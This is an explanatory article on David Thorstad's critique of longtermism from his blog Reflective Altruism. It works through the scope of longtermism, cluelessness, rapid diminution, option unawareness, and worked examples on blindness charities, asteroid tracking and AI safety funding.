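# Reflective Altruism's critique of longtermism: its scope, cluelessness and small probabilities

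## The blog and the claim it disputes

*Reflective Altruism* is a blog by the philosopher David Thorstad about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how individuals can do the most good. Thorstad launched it in December 2022 as *Ineffective Altruism*, while he was a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a centre for academic research on the same question. He wrote in *Blog update* (2023) that the name "hit much harder" than he had intended and misled readers about how serious the contents were. He had changed it by May 2023, and he moved to Vanderbilt University that autumn.

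The posts often run to 3,000 to 5,000 words and come in series, several of which are based on Thorstad's own papers. His stated aim is to use academic research to improve the effective altruism movement. He does not consider himself an effective altruist, but most of his readers are, and many of them are deeply involved in the movement.

Part of the blog concerns longtermism. According to Steele's *Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill coined the word in 2017 for the idea that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Thorstad uses a definition that is easier to test, which is that in a large class of decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. The scope of longtermism is the size of that class, and he thinks it is much smaller than many longtermists suppose.

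### Shared premises

Thorstad agrees with the people he criticizes about a good deal of moral theory. In 2023 Thorstad listed four philosophical views that he accepts or is "sympathetic to", without sorting the first kind from the second:

- Consequentialism: consequences alone make an act right or wrong.
- Totalism: one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing in total, summed over everyone who ever lives. An extra happy life ten thousand years from now counts for as much as one today.
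- Expected value maximization: the thing to do is to choose the option with the highest expected value. To find an option's expected value, multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five lives, so it beats saving four for certain.
- Fanaticism: a tiny enough chance of a large enough good can beat any certain modest good. Philosophers use the word as a label, and some of them defend the view.

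Totalism, expected value maximization and fanaticism together seem to lead almost directly to longtermism. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so future people may vastly outnumber those alive now. Under totalism, all of them count. Expected value maximization gives weight to even a slim chance of helping them, and fanaticism rules out ignoring that chance just because it is slim.

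Many objections to longtermism deny one of its premises. Some philosophers hold that bringing happy people into existence is neither good nor bad, in which case a lost future is a much smaller loss. Others give tiny probabilities less weight than expected value calculations would. Thorstad grants the premises and questions whether the calculations give the results longtermists claim. His critique is therefore internal, and a reader can hold all four views and still come to doubt that long-run effects settle most choices. Because he is sympathetic to fanaticism, he also cannot dismiss a vast future just because its probability is small, and has to argue that the expected value of that chance is lower than it looks.

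### How wide a scope longtermists claim

Longtermism started as a view about philanthropists, particularly those with no prior commitment to a cause, but its defenders soon extended it to other decisions. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) applies it to the most important decisions facing humanity today. Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis extended it to choices in global health. Owen Cotton-Barratt went furthest, in a 2021 essay on "everyday longtermism", which proposes using proxy goals to choose even the topic of a dinner-table conversation. These are nearer aims that tend to go along with far-future value, and Cotton-Barratt suggests them because nobody can calculate how such a conversation will affect the distant future. In a GPI talk on an early version of the argument in *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad stressed that Cotton-Barratt means all decisions,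 including how to vote, what to teach in schools and how to manage a workforce.

These claims differ in strength, and Thorstad is careful to distinguish them. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill made their claim about a wide class of decisions. In the 2021 version they limited it to the most important ones, though he reads both authors as still sympathetic to a fairly wide scope. They had also suggested that long-run effects might reverse the ranking of two public health programmes. Thorstad pointed out that they offered this only as a possibility, and that by the long run they meant decades, not centuries or millennia. At the other extreme, many opponents of longtermism think it holds for few or no decisions.

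Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish two forms of longtermism. The minimal form rests on a small set of risks to the far future and a small set of choices in which we should reduce them. The expansive form adds more ways of helping the future and more decisions that depend on it. Thorstad first disputes the expansive form, but in the final version of his paper he also disputes part of the minimal form.

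The scope of longtermism is a set of decisions, though readers sometimes take it to be a list of worthwhile causes. This confusion surfaced on the EA Forum, the movement's main online forum, in the discussion under a post by Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. One participant, Trammell, insisted that the scope is the set of decision situations in which the best act does most of its good in the long term. The definition matters because a single outstanding option could bring a great many decisions within the scope, provided it is available in all of them.

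### The exact target

Thorstad disputes only some of the claims that go by the name of longtermism. He addresses only the question of which options are best, which philosophers call an axiological question. Whether anyone is obliged to choose the best option is a separate, deontic question. For example, giving away most of one's income might be best without being a duty. Longtermists usually argue for the axiological claim first and then argue from it to the deontic one.

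He is also concerned with ex ante value, which is an option's expected value given what can be known when choosing. Ex post value is the value the option turns out to have. The two can differ enormously because a trivial choice may redirect history, which makes longtermism easier to believe as an ex post claim. But if nobody could have foreseen an effect, nobody had a reason to choose one way or the other because of it.

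The remaining restriction takes a little algebra, which Thorstad, in the accepted manuscript of *The scope of longtermism*, adapts from Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft. Split the value of an option into a short-term part and a long-term part:

V = S + L

This assumes that value is separable over time, so one can assess the two parts independently and add them. If Δ denotes a part's change from some baseline, such as doing nothing, and E denotes expected value, then an option's expected value is E[ΔS] + E[ΔL]. Two conditions follow.

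An option is near-best for the long term if E[ΔL] ≥ T × max E[ΔL], where E[ΔL] is the option's expected long-term benefit and the maximum is taken over all available options. Thorstad suggests a threshold T of 0.9, which means the option's expected long-term benefit must be at least 90% of the highest available.

An option is a swamping option if E[ΔL] > max |E[ΔS]|. This means its expected long-term benefit is larger than the expected short-term benefit or harm of every available option, including itself.

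Thorstad disputes "swamping axiological strong longtermism" ("swamping longtermism" for short), which is true of a decision when the best option ex ante meets both conditions. Two invented decisions, with expected values in arbitrary units, show what it includes and excludes.

| Decision | Option | Short-term | Long-term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| First | B | 1 | 30 | 31 |
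| Second | C | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Second | D | 1 | 8.5 | 9.5 |

In the first decision, B is best, by 31 to 11. It has the highest long-term benefit, 30, which is larger than any available short-term effect (the largest is A's 10), so swamping longtermism is true here. Anyone who looked only at the near future would have picked A, a much worse option.

C is the best option in the second decision. The most long-term good available is D's 8.5, and 90% of that is 7.65, so C's 8 counts as near-best and the best option is a longtermist one. But C does not swamp, because 8 is less than 10. Someone who had never thought about the far future would also have chosen C. Thorstad's critique does not apply to cases like this.

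If B's long-term benefit were 8 instead of 30, A would be better overall, by 11 to 9. Longtermism would then be false of the decision in any form, even though B would still be far better for the future. Thorstad thinks most human decisions are more like this one than like the original choice between A and B.

The definition gives an odd result if the first decision also includes an option that does 40 units of short-term harm and nothing else. B is still best by a wide margin, but its 30 units no longer exceed every short-term effect in size, so strictly it is no longer a swamping option. Thorstad's argument doesn't depend on such cases, and a longtermist could fairly ask to set such options aside.

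In the talk, Thorstad used a factor of ten as a rough mark of how far the long-term benefit must exceed short-term effects for "strong" swamping, where short-term effects drop out of the choice. To reconstruct the arithmetic, let M be the size of the largest expected short-term effect. Any two options differ by at most 2M in the short term, so the best option overall can trail the best long-term option by at most 2M in long-term benefit. If the top long-term benefit is 10M, the best option overall must have at least 80% of it. At 20M it must have at least 90%, which meets the threshold. One option with a large enough expected long-term benefit therefore makes swamping longtermism true of a whole decision, whatever the other options are. Defenders need to find one such option, and sceptics need to show that there isn't one or that its expected benefit is much smaller than claimed.

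Setting aside cases like C is a real restriction, because some people think that what is best for the near future is usually close to best for the far future too. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, argues for economic growth on both counts. Thorstad does not try to refute this view, and admitted in the talk that assessing it in general is very hard. Thorstad gives three reasons for concentrating on swamping. First, the leading philosophical arguments for longtermism rely on it. Second, it is the version that would change people's choices most, because it implies that the options they would have thought best often are not. Third, longtermists rely on it to move from "best" to "obligatory". They argue that the stakes are large enough to override competing duties and personal prerogatives, and this argument weakens as the long-term benefit shrinks towards the size of ordinary short-term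 ones.

### From working paper to journal

The argument first appeared in June 2021 as GPI Working Paper 6-2021 and has changed since. The early version rested on what Thorstad called the rarity thesis, which holds that the vast majority of options people face are not swamping options. From this he argued that longtermism often fails within a single cause area, such as a choice between two antimalaria programmes, and fails even more often when one allows for options people have never thought of. But he conceded that swamping longtermism was plausibly true for a present-day philanthropist free to give to any cause.

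A revised text, Thorstad (2021), *The scope of longtermism*, keeps the old number and date on its cover but cites work from 2022. It replaces the rarity thesis with three "scope-limiting factors": large long-term effects may be too improbable to add much, possible benefits and harms may largely cancel, and people may not know of the options that would do the most good. GPI's summary of the paper, Harris, *Summary*, described this version in December 2023.

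The reorganization helps the argument because longtermism is a claim about decisions. Each decision has its own set of options, and a rare option can still appear in many decisions. Having named the conditions that keep an option from swamping, Thorstad can check a particular decision for each of them. He can also ask longtermists to show, case by case, that the conditions are absent or that swamping longtermism holds despite them.

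Thorstad's claims also grew stronger. In the revised working paper, the scope of longtermism "may be narrower" than many longtermists suppose, while in the introduction to the accepted manuscript it is "far narrower". He also concedes less. He now grants, only for the sake of argument, the case of the United States Congress deciding in the early 1990s to pay for a survey of dangerous asteroids. In the talk, he had used the same survey as a model for what a donor might do today. The final paper treats it as a special case and casts doubt on many present-day efforts to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential).

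The *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* published the paper in 2025. Thorstad had begun a blog series on it in 2024, with an introduction and posts on the first two factors. A fourth part, on unawareness of options, followed on 7 March 2025. By late May he had published another post, which a commenter quoted in the discussion under Mathers's question. In that post, Thorstad accepts that the scope of longtermism cannot be empty, but maintains that cases like the asteroid survey are more special than they appear.

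## A gift to prevent childhood blindness: why long-run effects may not decide it

A donor has $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness and is choosing among the half-dozen best-known organizations that do this work. The obvious reason to give is that some children will keep their sight. Nick Beckstead suggested in his 2013 thesis that this benefit may be small compared with its later effects. Children who can see contribute more to the economy as adults, which may speed up a country's development and perhaps change the course of the world. If those effects are large enough in expectation, the donor should choose an organization for its influence on the distant future, and the number of children it treats hardly matters.

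Thorstad thinks Beckstead's suggestion is false for most individual children. One person seldom makes a lasting difference to the far future, and a person who does may make it worse. The few gifts that would do enormous long-run good may also be ones no donor could think of. These are the three scope-limiting factors applied to a single decision, and each is open to a different objection.

### Rapid diminution

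Large effects are usually less likely than small ones. If probability falls fast enough as size grows, the largest effects add almost nothing to expected value. Thorstad calls this rapid diminution. He illustrates it with a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the long-term effect is within ten lives of zero, and less than a one-in-a-million chance that it saves more than fifty lives.

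A curve centred on zero has a mean of zero however wide it is. To isolate the work that the thin tail does, count only the good outcomes and treat the bad ones as zero. The expected upside is then

10 / √(2π) ≈ 4 lives.

Benefits above fifty lives contribute only about 0.000015 of a life to that total. Four lives is still a lot for $5,000, since Thorstad puts the cost of saving one life through the best near-term charities at several thousand dollars. But it is tiny compared with the numbers in longtermist arguments.

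Now suppose the chance of saving more than x lives is 1/x, for every x above one. Each tenfold range of sizes (10 to 100 lives, or one billion to ten billion) then adds 2.3 lives to the mean, so the mean has no limit. But it grows slowly as larger effects are included. If no effect can exceed 10¹⁶ lives, which Greaves and Tarsney give as a typical lower-end estimate of the number of future people, the mean is only about 38. If the tail falls as 1/√x instead, the same cap gives a mean of about 200 million. The mean therefore depends heavily on the shape of the far tail, and Thorstad does not claim that the normal curve is always the right model.

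Thorstad's evidence for thin tails comes from persistence studies, which look for effects of historical events that last for generations. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, economists found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas, though bombing would be expected to have lasting effects. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Thorstad accepts that the atomic bombs had other lasting effects, since they ended a major war.

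Some researchers in the field do find long-run effects. They trace present-day gender roles to the introduction of the plough, and low trust and incomes in parts of Africa to the slave trade. Thorstad answers that there are few such findings and that critics dispute many of them. He adds that the short-term effects were usually of comparable importance. The slave trade, for example, killed and enslaved millions of people. This second reply is his most useful, because swamping longtermism requires long-term effects to be larger than the short-term ones, not merely to persist.

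In the discussion under Mathers's post, Trammell objected to the Hiroshima example because a city can regain its old population and still be smaller than it would have been. If a city that grows by 2% a year falls ten years behind its old path and stays behind, it will have about 18% fewer people at every later date, and most of the bombing's effects could still lie in the future. Trammell is right that comparing the city with its own past cannot rule this out. The objection is weaker against the studies that compared bombed areas with areas that largely escaped, because a permanent lag should appear as a gap between them, although noisy data could hide it. Those studies, however, cannot detect changes that affected the whole country equally.

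A lag may also do less harm than it seems to. Greaves and Tarsney argue that if welfare on Earth eventually levels off, faster growth only gets humanity to the plateau sooner, and the total gain may be modest. This weakens one of the two ways Beckstead thinks preventing a child's blindness could affect the far future, the one that depends on economic development. They make an exception for space settlement, because the number of galaxies within reach falls every year, so an earlier start could raise the plateau.

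This research is weak evidence about rare, extreme effects. If economists examined 300 comparable events and found no lasting effect in any, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. A longtermist can rely on a far smaller probability, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. Because Thorstad is sympathetic to fanaticism, he has to ask why anyone should think this gift has such a chance, and why that chance should exceed the chance of doing equal harm. He concedes that rapid diminution is not enough on its own, because some acts have a real chance of changing the future far more than they change the present.

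### Washing out

A careless driver might run over the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent. A child who keeps her sight might likewise grow up to prevent a war or start one. When the possible benefits and harms are about equally likely and equally large, they cancel in expectation, however large they are. Thorstad has two main arguments that this effect, called washing out, is common.

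One reason is that evidence about long-run effects is scarce. Someone who knew nothing about these effects would have no grounds to expect good ones more than bad ones, so many Bayesians (who treat beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence) would start with a probability distribution symmetric around zero. Weak evidence will not move it far.

The other is that people are bad at long-range forecasting, or at least have never shown otherwise. The few studies of forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead give mixed results, and Thorstad knows of none that test forecasts over centuries, outside narrow scientific fields. Very few economists or risk analysts will attempt such forecasts, and those who advise on very long-term risks increasingly plan without assigning probabilities. Value is also harder to predict than any one of its components. An analyst can estimate how many malaria deaths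 a supply of bed nets will prevent, but the nets also affect population, economic growth and government services. Thorstad remarks that even in hindsight it is hard to say whether Rome's sack of Carthage was good or bad for us.

For a formal version he borrows a model from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Before seeing any forecast, the donor's beliefs about a gift's long-term value follow a normal curve around zero, with standard deviation σprior. The forecast equals the true value plus a random error with standard deviation σnoise. The donor's best estimate is then the forecast multiplied by

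D = 1 / (1 + σ²noise / σ²prior).

Suppose σnoise is 100 lives and σprior is 10. The ratio of their squares is 100, so D is 1/101, and a forecast of 1,000 lives saved shrinks to about 10. The donor learns almost nothing from the forecast, as the standard deviation of their beliefs falls only from 10 lives to 9.95.

On the example's assumptions, a forecast of 1,000 lives lies about ten standard deviations from zero and should almost never occur. A donor who received one should question those assumptions before accepting the estimate of ten lives. Much of the shrinkage also comes from the thin tails of the normal prior. With a heavy-tailed prior and the same noise, such an extreme forecast would hardly shrink. The calculation therefore assumes rapid diminution, so it gives a longtermist who doubts rapid diminution no independent reason to accept it.

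Astronomical stakes would also require a tiny D. If an act is forecast to raise humanity's chance of a long future by one in a billion, and 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the forecast benefit is worth ten million lives. Reducing that to less than one life requires a D below one in ten million, so the standard deviation of the noise must be over 3,000 times that of the prior. Partial cancellation has the same problem, because if 99.9% of the ten million lives cancel, 10,000 remain.

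Thorstad may be justified in assuming a very small D in the case of blindness, where nobody has a serious forecast. Greaves and Tarsney, who are friendlier to longtermism, suggest something similar for choices where the probabilities are "squishy". They would start fairly confident that any one choice barely changes the odds of different long-term outcomes, and would update very little on ambiguous evidence. They also note MacAskill's reply that the case against such projects rests on equally squishy probabilities.

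### Cluelessness

If long-run effects wash out, the donor can treat their value as roughly zero and compare organizations without them. A donor who is clueless about these effects is in a worse position, because they cannot tell whether the effects make one gift better or worse than another.

Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of cluelessness in a 2016 paper. In simple cluelessness, we have no more reason to expect the unknown effects to be good than bad. Driving to the shops delays other drivers, which may change who meets whom and which children are born, but nothing suggests that those children will be better or worse for the world than the ones who would otherwise have been born. In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to expect good effects and others to expect bad ones, with no principled way to weigh them. For instance, the blindness gift might speed up economic growth, and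 Greaves and Tarsney find it unclear whether faster growth would raise or lower existential risk.

Treating the possibilities as equally likely is reasonable in simple cases. *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* cites several philosophers, including Thorstad, for the view that this loses its appeal in complex cases. Having conflicting evidence is different from having no evidence, and the conflicting evidence need not balance. Thorstad grants in a footnote that it may be wrong to assume complete symmetry in complex cases.

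In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen draws the uncomfortable conclusion from this that even a careful comparison of two organizations may not settle which one a donor should support. He represents deep uncertainty by a set of reasonable probability assignments and applies the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every assignment in the set. Suppose gift A beats gift B by 3 units in the short term, while the long-term difference ranges from −500 to +800 depending on the assignment. A's overall advantage then ranges from −497 to +803, so the rule permits either gift.

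The forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* contrasts the donor's position with that of someone planning their own life. Over the next 60 years, a person's acts will also change who is born, but most of those changes won't affect that person in any systematic way, and their effects plausibly cancel out. A donor who cares equally about everyone, for all time, can't rely on this reasoning.

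Greaves warned against exaggerating how often everyday decisions involve complex cluelessness, and Thorstad offers an explanation of why they might not. If the long-term difference between A and B ranges only from −1 to +2, then A is better by between 2 and 5 units on every assignment. The donor can then know which gift is better without knowing anything useful about the far future. This explanation is coherent, but it requires a narrow range. Symmetry can't establish that in a complex case, so the explanation has to rely on rapid diminution, whose tail is untested. If the range is wide, no gift is best, so none is best because of the far future, and Beckstead's conclusion fails. The ordinary conclusion that the donor should pick the organization that saves the most children's sight also fails.

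In *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), Mogensen and Thorstad argued that people can rationally use simple decision procedures that ignore most or all information about long-run effects. This defends how the donor decides, but it doesn't show which gift is better. Thorstad counts cluelessness among the familiar challenges to longtermism, and he discussed it on the blog in a post about Regina Rini's review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*.

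### Option unawareness

Thorstad supposes that there may be seventeen children somewhere in the world whose treatment, each on a specific day, would greatly improve the long-term future. In principle, someone might work this out from evidence available now, though the calculation would be astronomically complex. If treating them this way counts as one of the donor's options, swamping longtermism may well be true of the decision. But the donor is choosing among half a dozen organizations and has never thought of such a plan.

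Thorstad follows decision theorists who leave such options out. He draws a comparison with someone cornered in an alley who could escape by breaking a pipe and spraying the attackers with steam. A person who runs or fights because the pipe never came to mind hasn't chosen irrationally.

The number of options matters because one swamping option can be enough. Suppose one option in 10,000 swamps, and that options are independent draws. A list of twelve contains at least one about 0.1% of the time:

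1 − 0.9999¹² ≈ 0.0012.

A list of a million options almost always contains at least one that qualifies. So even if rapid diminution and washing out disqualify nearly every option, swamping longtermism could hold for the set of all physically possible options but fail for the short lists people choose from.

But real options are not independent draws. Six blindness charities that use similar methods may all swamp or all fail to. People also look for good options, and a donor who searches for long-run benefits will do better than chance. Greaves and MacAskill propose funding research to find and evaluate new options. Thorstad replies that the value of this research depends on how likely it is to succeed and how good its discoveries would be, and that he means a deeper unawareness than a few hours' reading could fix. The argument also depends on restricting the donor to blindness. A donor who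 can give to any cause has other options, such as asteroid tracking, and needs to know of only one that swamps.

A person can also be unaware of outcomes. The donor may know every organization on the list but never have thought of the consequence that will matter most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force because the benefits of science had not occurred to them. They treat this as ordinary uncertainty, under which people can still act rationally by their own standards. Anthony DiGiovanni and other critics disagreed in 2025, arguing that any value assigned to possibilities nobody has conceived of would be arbitrary. Their argument is more sweeping than Thorstad's, because unawareness of outcomes threatens any ranking meant to cover the whole future, while unawareness of options only removes exotic alternatives and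 leaves the ordinary comparison between charities intact.

### Breakfast cereal

Greaves and Tarsney consider whether the far future could determine the right choice in decisions much smaller than a $5,000 gift, such as what to have for breakfast. Expansive longtermism, as they describe it, applies to nearly every decision that nearly anyone makes, and would remain true for decades even if more than half of world GDP went to improving the far future.

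Money is one link between breakfast and the long-term future. If someone gives half of what is left in her bank account each month to an organization that works to prevent engineered pandemics, buying a more expensive cereal reduces her donation. Greaves and Tarsney call a more general version of this the many levers argument. Economic growth, population, education and norms of tolerance all make some difference to the long-term future, and almost every choice slightly affects at least one of them. An expensive breakfast leaves less to save, and a nutritious one makes the morning more productive. The reasons for thinking growth good or bad in the long run probably don't balance exactly, so even a small effect on growth has some expected value. Multiplied across 10³⁰ future lives, that value may outweigh the taste of the cereal.

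That multiplication is the appeal to astronomical stakes, and Greaves and Tarsney call the reasoning "suggestive but inconclusive". Much depends on whether reducing existential risk beats the best near-term spending by one or two orders of magnitude or by ten or more. If only a millionth of a choice's effect reaches the far future, an advantage of 100 to 1 shrinks to almost nothing, while an advantage of ten billion to one is still 10,000 to 1. The ratio matters just as much for society's budget. Greaves and Tarsney assume logarithmic returns and current spending on existential risk of 0.001% of world GDP. They calculate that the best level of spending is under 1% of GDP if a further dollar there does ten times as much good as a dollar given to people in extreme poverty, and about 71% if it does 10,000 times as much.

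Thorstad answers that the value of reducing existential risk is often not astronomical, and that rapid diminution and washing out apply to the levers too. Washing out is vulnerable to the many levers argument because inexact cancellation leaves a remainder. But the remainder can guide a choice, even one between cereals, only if the chooser can tell which option it makes better, and knowing that growth matters "in one direction or another" doesn't tell them that.

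Someone who really would donate every dollar saved at breakfast is a harder case for Thorstad. If the donation does even ten times as much good as the nicer cereal, nearly all of it in the far future, the cheaper cereal is the better choice, and the argument needs no astronomical figure. Someone who gives to bed nets faces the same pressure to buy the cheaper cereal, so the pressure comes as much from the chance to donate as from the size of the future. But Greaves and Tarsney point out that most people give nothing to reducing existential risk. Their choice of breakfast can affect the far future only in much weaker ways, such as through the growth rate, and in their case the many levers argument does need the astronomical stakes that Thorstad denies.

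## Asteroid tracking and AI safety: one case granted, one disputed

In the early 1990s the United States Congress considered paying for a search for dangerous asteroids. It could have spent the money on any other programme, so it had far more options than a donor choosing between blindness charities. Congress funded the search, and the resulting group of projects, the Space Guard Survey, has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. NASA classes asteroids of this size as catastrophic, partly because the change in climate after an impact could ruin agriculture worldwide. Thorstad puts the survey's cost at $70 million.

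Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that swamping longtermism was true of the decision on the asteroid survey. Preventing extinction has lasting effects, astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and Congress knew of a programme that would track them at a reasonable price. The three factors that count against swamping longtermism may therefore be largely absent. His estimate of the survey's value makes it look like an extraordinary bargain, but the arithmetic is wrong.

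### What the survey cost per life

The estimate uses 10¹³ expected future lives, the bottom of the range Thorstad reports, which extends to 10⁵⁵. It assumes that the survey can predict impacts only in the next century, that asteroids over a kilometre across strike about once in 6,000 centuries, and that an undetected strike would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Thorstad concludes that the survey cost about $7 per expected future life saved, while the best near-term charities need several thousand dollars to save a life.

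Those inputs actually give

10¹³ × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,700 lives,

which comes to about $42,000 each. Leaving out the impact frequency gives ten million lives and exactly $7, so that is probably what happened. Thorstad's footnote on the method does include the frequency, which suggests a slip in the calculation. The mistake predates the accepted manuscript, because Thorstad's revised working paper has the same figure and describes the same method. The frequency itself is not in much doubt. Apollo Surveys, which polled 34 specialists, reports about one such impact every 550,000 years.

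Even the $42,000 figure is based on the assumption that humanity would survive any impact it detected in advance. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, uses a placeholder of a 5% chance that a warning would avert the damage. The table applies both assumptions to Thorstad's inputs.

| Expected future lives | Cost per life if warning always works | Cost per life if it works 1 time in 20 |
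|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | $42,000 | $840,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | $4,200 | $84,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | $42 | $840 |

Greaves and MacAskill compare the survey with antimalarial bed nets, which save a life for about $4,000 according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. At the lowest population estimate, the survey costs ten times as much per life saved as bed nets. At 10¹⁴ lives, it costs roughly the same if warning always works, and at 10¹⁶ it is cheaper on either assumption.

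The correction doesn't weaken Thorstad's critique, because the error favoured longtermists in a case he already granted them. But that case now holds only if the future is larger than the most conservative estimate.

Newberry assumes both a higher extinction risk and a higher cost than Thorstad. He counts only asteroids at least ten kilometres across as a threat to humanity's survival. These are far rarer than smaller ones, with a 1-in-1.5-million chance of an impact per century, but he gives each impact a 1% chance of causing extinction. That makes the total risk about 40 times what Thorstad assumes. He also warns that the $70 million, a 2013 estimate, may omit some costs, and puts total spending to date nearer $600 million. With 10¹⁴ future lives, he gets about $18,000 per life. Greaves and MacAskill use his risk figures but a cost of $71 million, and get about $2,000 per life. At that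 population, the survey is more cost-effective than bed nets if it costs $71 million, but less cost-effective at Newberry's higher figure.

Newberry also values the survey assuming that no asteroid could cause extinction, but that one between one and ten kilometres across would kill about 1.9 billion people. The programme then saves a life for about $31,600 at the higher cost, or about $3,700 if the cost is $70 million. He notes that governments commonly value a statistical life at around $9 million. Thorstad suggests that Congress may have funded the survey for longtermist reasons, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have supported it too.

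### AI safety by the same tests

Many longtermists rate AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing disasters, well above asteroid tracking. Thorstad thinks AI safety lacks most of what makes the asteroid case special. He claims to have shown that the same three factors count against the case for AI safety, but not that they refute it.

The asteroid and AI cases are most alike in how long their effects last. Greaves and MacAskill call both the existence and the non-existence of humanity "persistent states", conditions that tend to last for a very long time. An act that changes which state the world ends up in has effects that do not fade, and extinction caused by AI would be just as permanent as extinction caused by an asteroid.

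Thorstad replies with a dilemma. If existential risk is high, another catastrophe will probably follow the one we prevent, so preventing it gains little. If risk is low, it will be hard to find a catastrophe that is about to happen and stop it. The first problem applies to asteroids too, and he concedes in a footnote that pessimism about existential risk would make the survey's lasting benefit less clear. The second applies much less to asteroids, because astronomers know where to look even though an impact is very unlikely, while nobody has a comparable way to search for the AI system that will cause a disaster.

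Thorstad also expects rapid diminution because AI is a large, well-funded industry that even wealthy philanthropists may struggle to shift or delay. His example is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Effective altruists invested at least $30 million and many hours of work in it, hoping to make the industry more careful. By late 2023, many longtermists no longer considered OpenAI a strong advocate for safety. Longtermists also lost their seats on its board in the dispute that November over the dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

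This one failure shows that buying influence over a company is risky, but it provides little evidence about technical research. It also doesn't settle whether the investment was a good bet, because a project worth funding for its one-in-a-hundred chance of success will usually fail.

AI safety does receive far less money than AI development, though. Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast Into AI Safety, estimated in an episode recorded with Thorstad in October 2025 that about $180 million went to AI safety in 2024, while private investment in AI was about $150 billion. This ratio of roughly 800 to 1 makes it harder for donors to change the industry's direction. It may also mean that the best safety projects still lack funding, in which case an extra dollar could do more good than it would in a better-funded field.

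The two cases differ more sharply in their evidence. Scientists have studied past asteroid impacts and understand what determines their force well enough to build reasonably good models of the damage. Astronomy is also one of the few fields with a good record of prediction over centuries, and NASA scientists were willing to make the forecast that the asteroid case depends on. Thorstad thinks there is less evidence about the risk from AI and that it is harder to predict. Greaves and MacAskill agree that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and they rely on expert surveys and their own judgement.

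Still, the asteroid calculation combines astronomy with estimates of the chance that an impact would cause extinction and the chance that a warning would save us. Newberry says there is no scientific consensus that even a very large asteroid would end humanity, and his one-in-twenty figure is admittedly a placeholder. The sound input is how often asteroids hit, and AI safety has no comparably sound input.

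The difficulty of forecasting value, rather than a single quantity, matters less for extinction, because a donor mainly has to judge whether humanity's survival would be good. Greaves and MacAskill also worry that an authoritarian government could use AI to entrench its ideology for as long as civilization lasts. The difficulty matters more in that case, because the future might contain just as many people as it would without the regime, and a donor would have to compare the value of two inhabited futures.

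Efforts to reduce a risk can also increase it. Thorstad points out that the money for OpenAI may have helped to build a company that will develop dangerous systems, and that the board dispute may have reduced longtermists' influence in the technology industry. He adds that longtermists lobbied for limits on US exports of computing chips to China, which may have worsened relations between the two countries. His source for this is a 2023 article in the magazine *Jacobin*.

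Asteroid work has a similar problem, because technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it. Thorstad mentions that some people think this technology is more dangerous than the asteroids, but he sets the worry aside and grants the case. For AI, he treats the possibility of backfiring as a reason to expect washing out. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be "overly pessimistic" to think AI safety work no more likely to succeed than to do harm. The OpenAI and export examples show how it can do harm, but they don't show that harm is about as likely as success.

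The third factor, option unawareness, fits AI safety least well. Congress was considering a specific programme. Longtermists think AI safety donors also have a specific option, which is to fund research, while opponents doubt both the risk and the effectiveness of the research. Thorstad takes this to mean that, in the opponents' view, nobody has yet identified a swamping option. But a donor who doubts the value of a research group still knows that funding it is an option. The doubt is about what the money would achieve, so it falls under the other two factors.

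### Newer evidence and present lives

Thorstad's AI examples date from 2023 or earlier. AI systems have since become far more capable, and researchers can now directly study some behaviour they could once only speculate about. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore weakens the claim that we know almost nothing about the danger. Evidence about whether safety methods work matters more to a donor, because money might not be able to reduce even a serious danger.

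Neither kind of evidence helps much in estimating how many people will live after an averted disaster, or how long humanity would survive. A donor could therefore become much more worried about AI over the next twenty years without a better estimate of the value of the far future.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters with standard cost-benefit analysis, without relying on longtermism. They think the longtermist argument goes too far, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

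A donor who compares AI safety with the best health charities sets a harder test than a government does. In the interview, Thorstad said that effective altruists had moved money away from saving lives at about $5,000 each, which gives them "a pretty high bar" to clear. At that price, $1 billion saves 200,000 people, or one in 40,000 of the roughly eight billion alive. Counting only present lives, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by one in 40,000 to do as well. Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious estimate is a reduction of one in 100,000, which would fall short, though the work would still look cheap to a government that values a life at $9 million.

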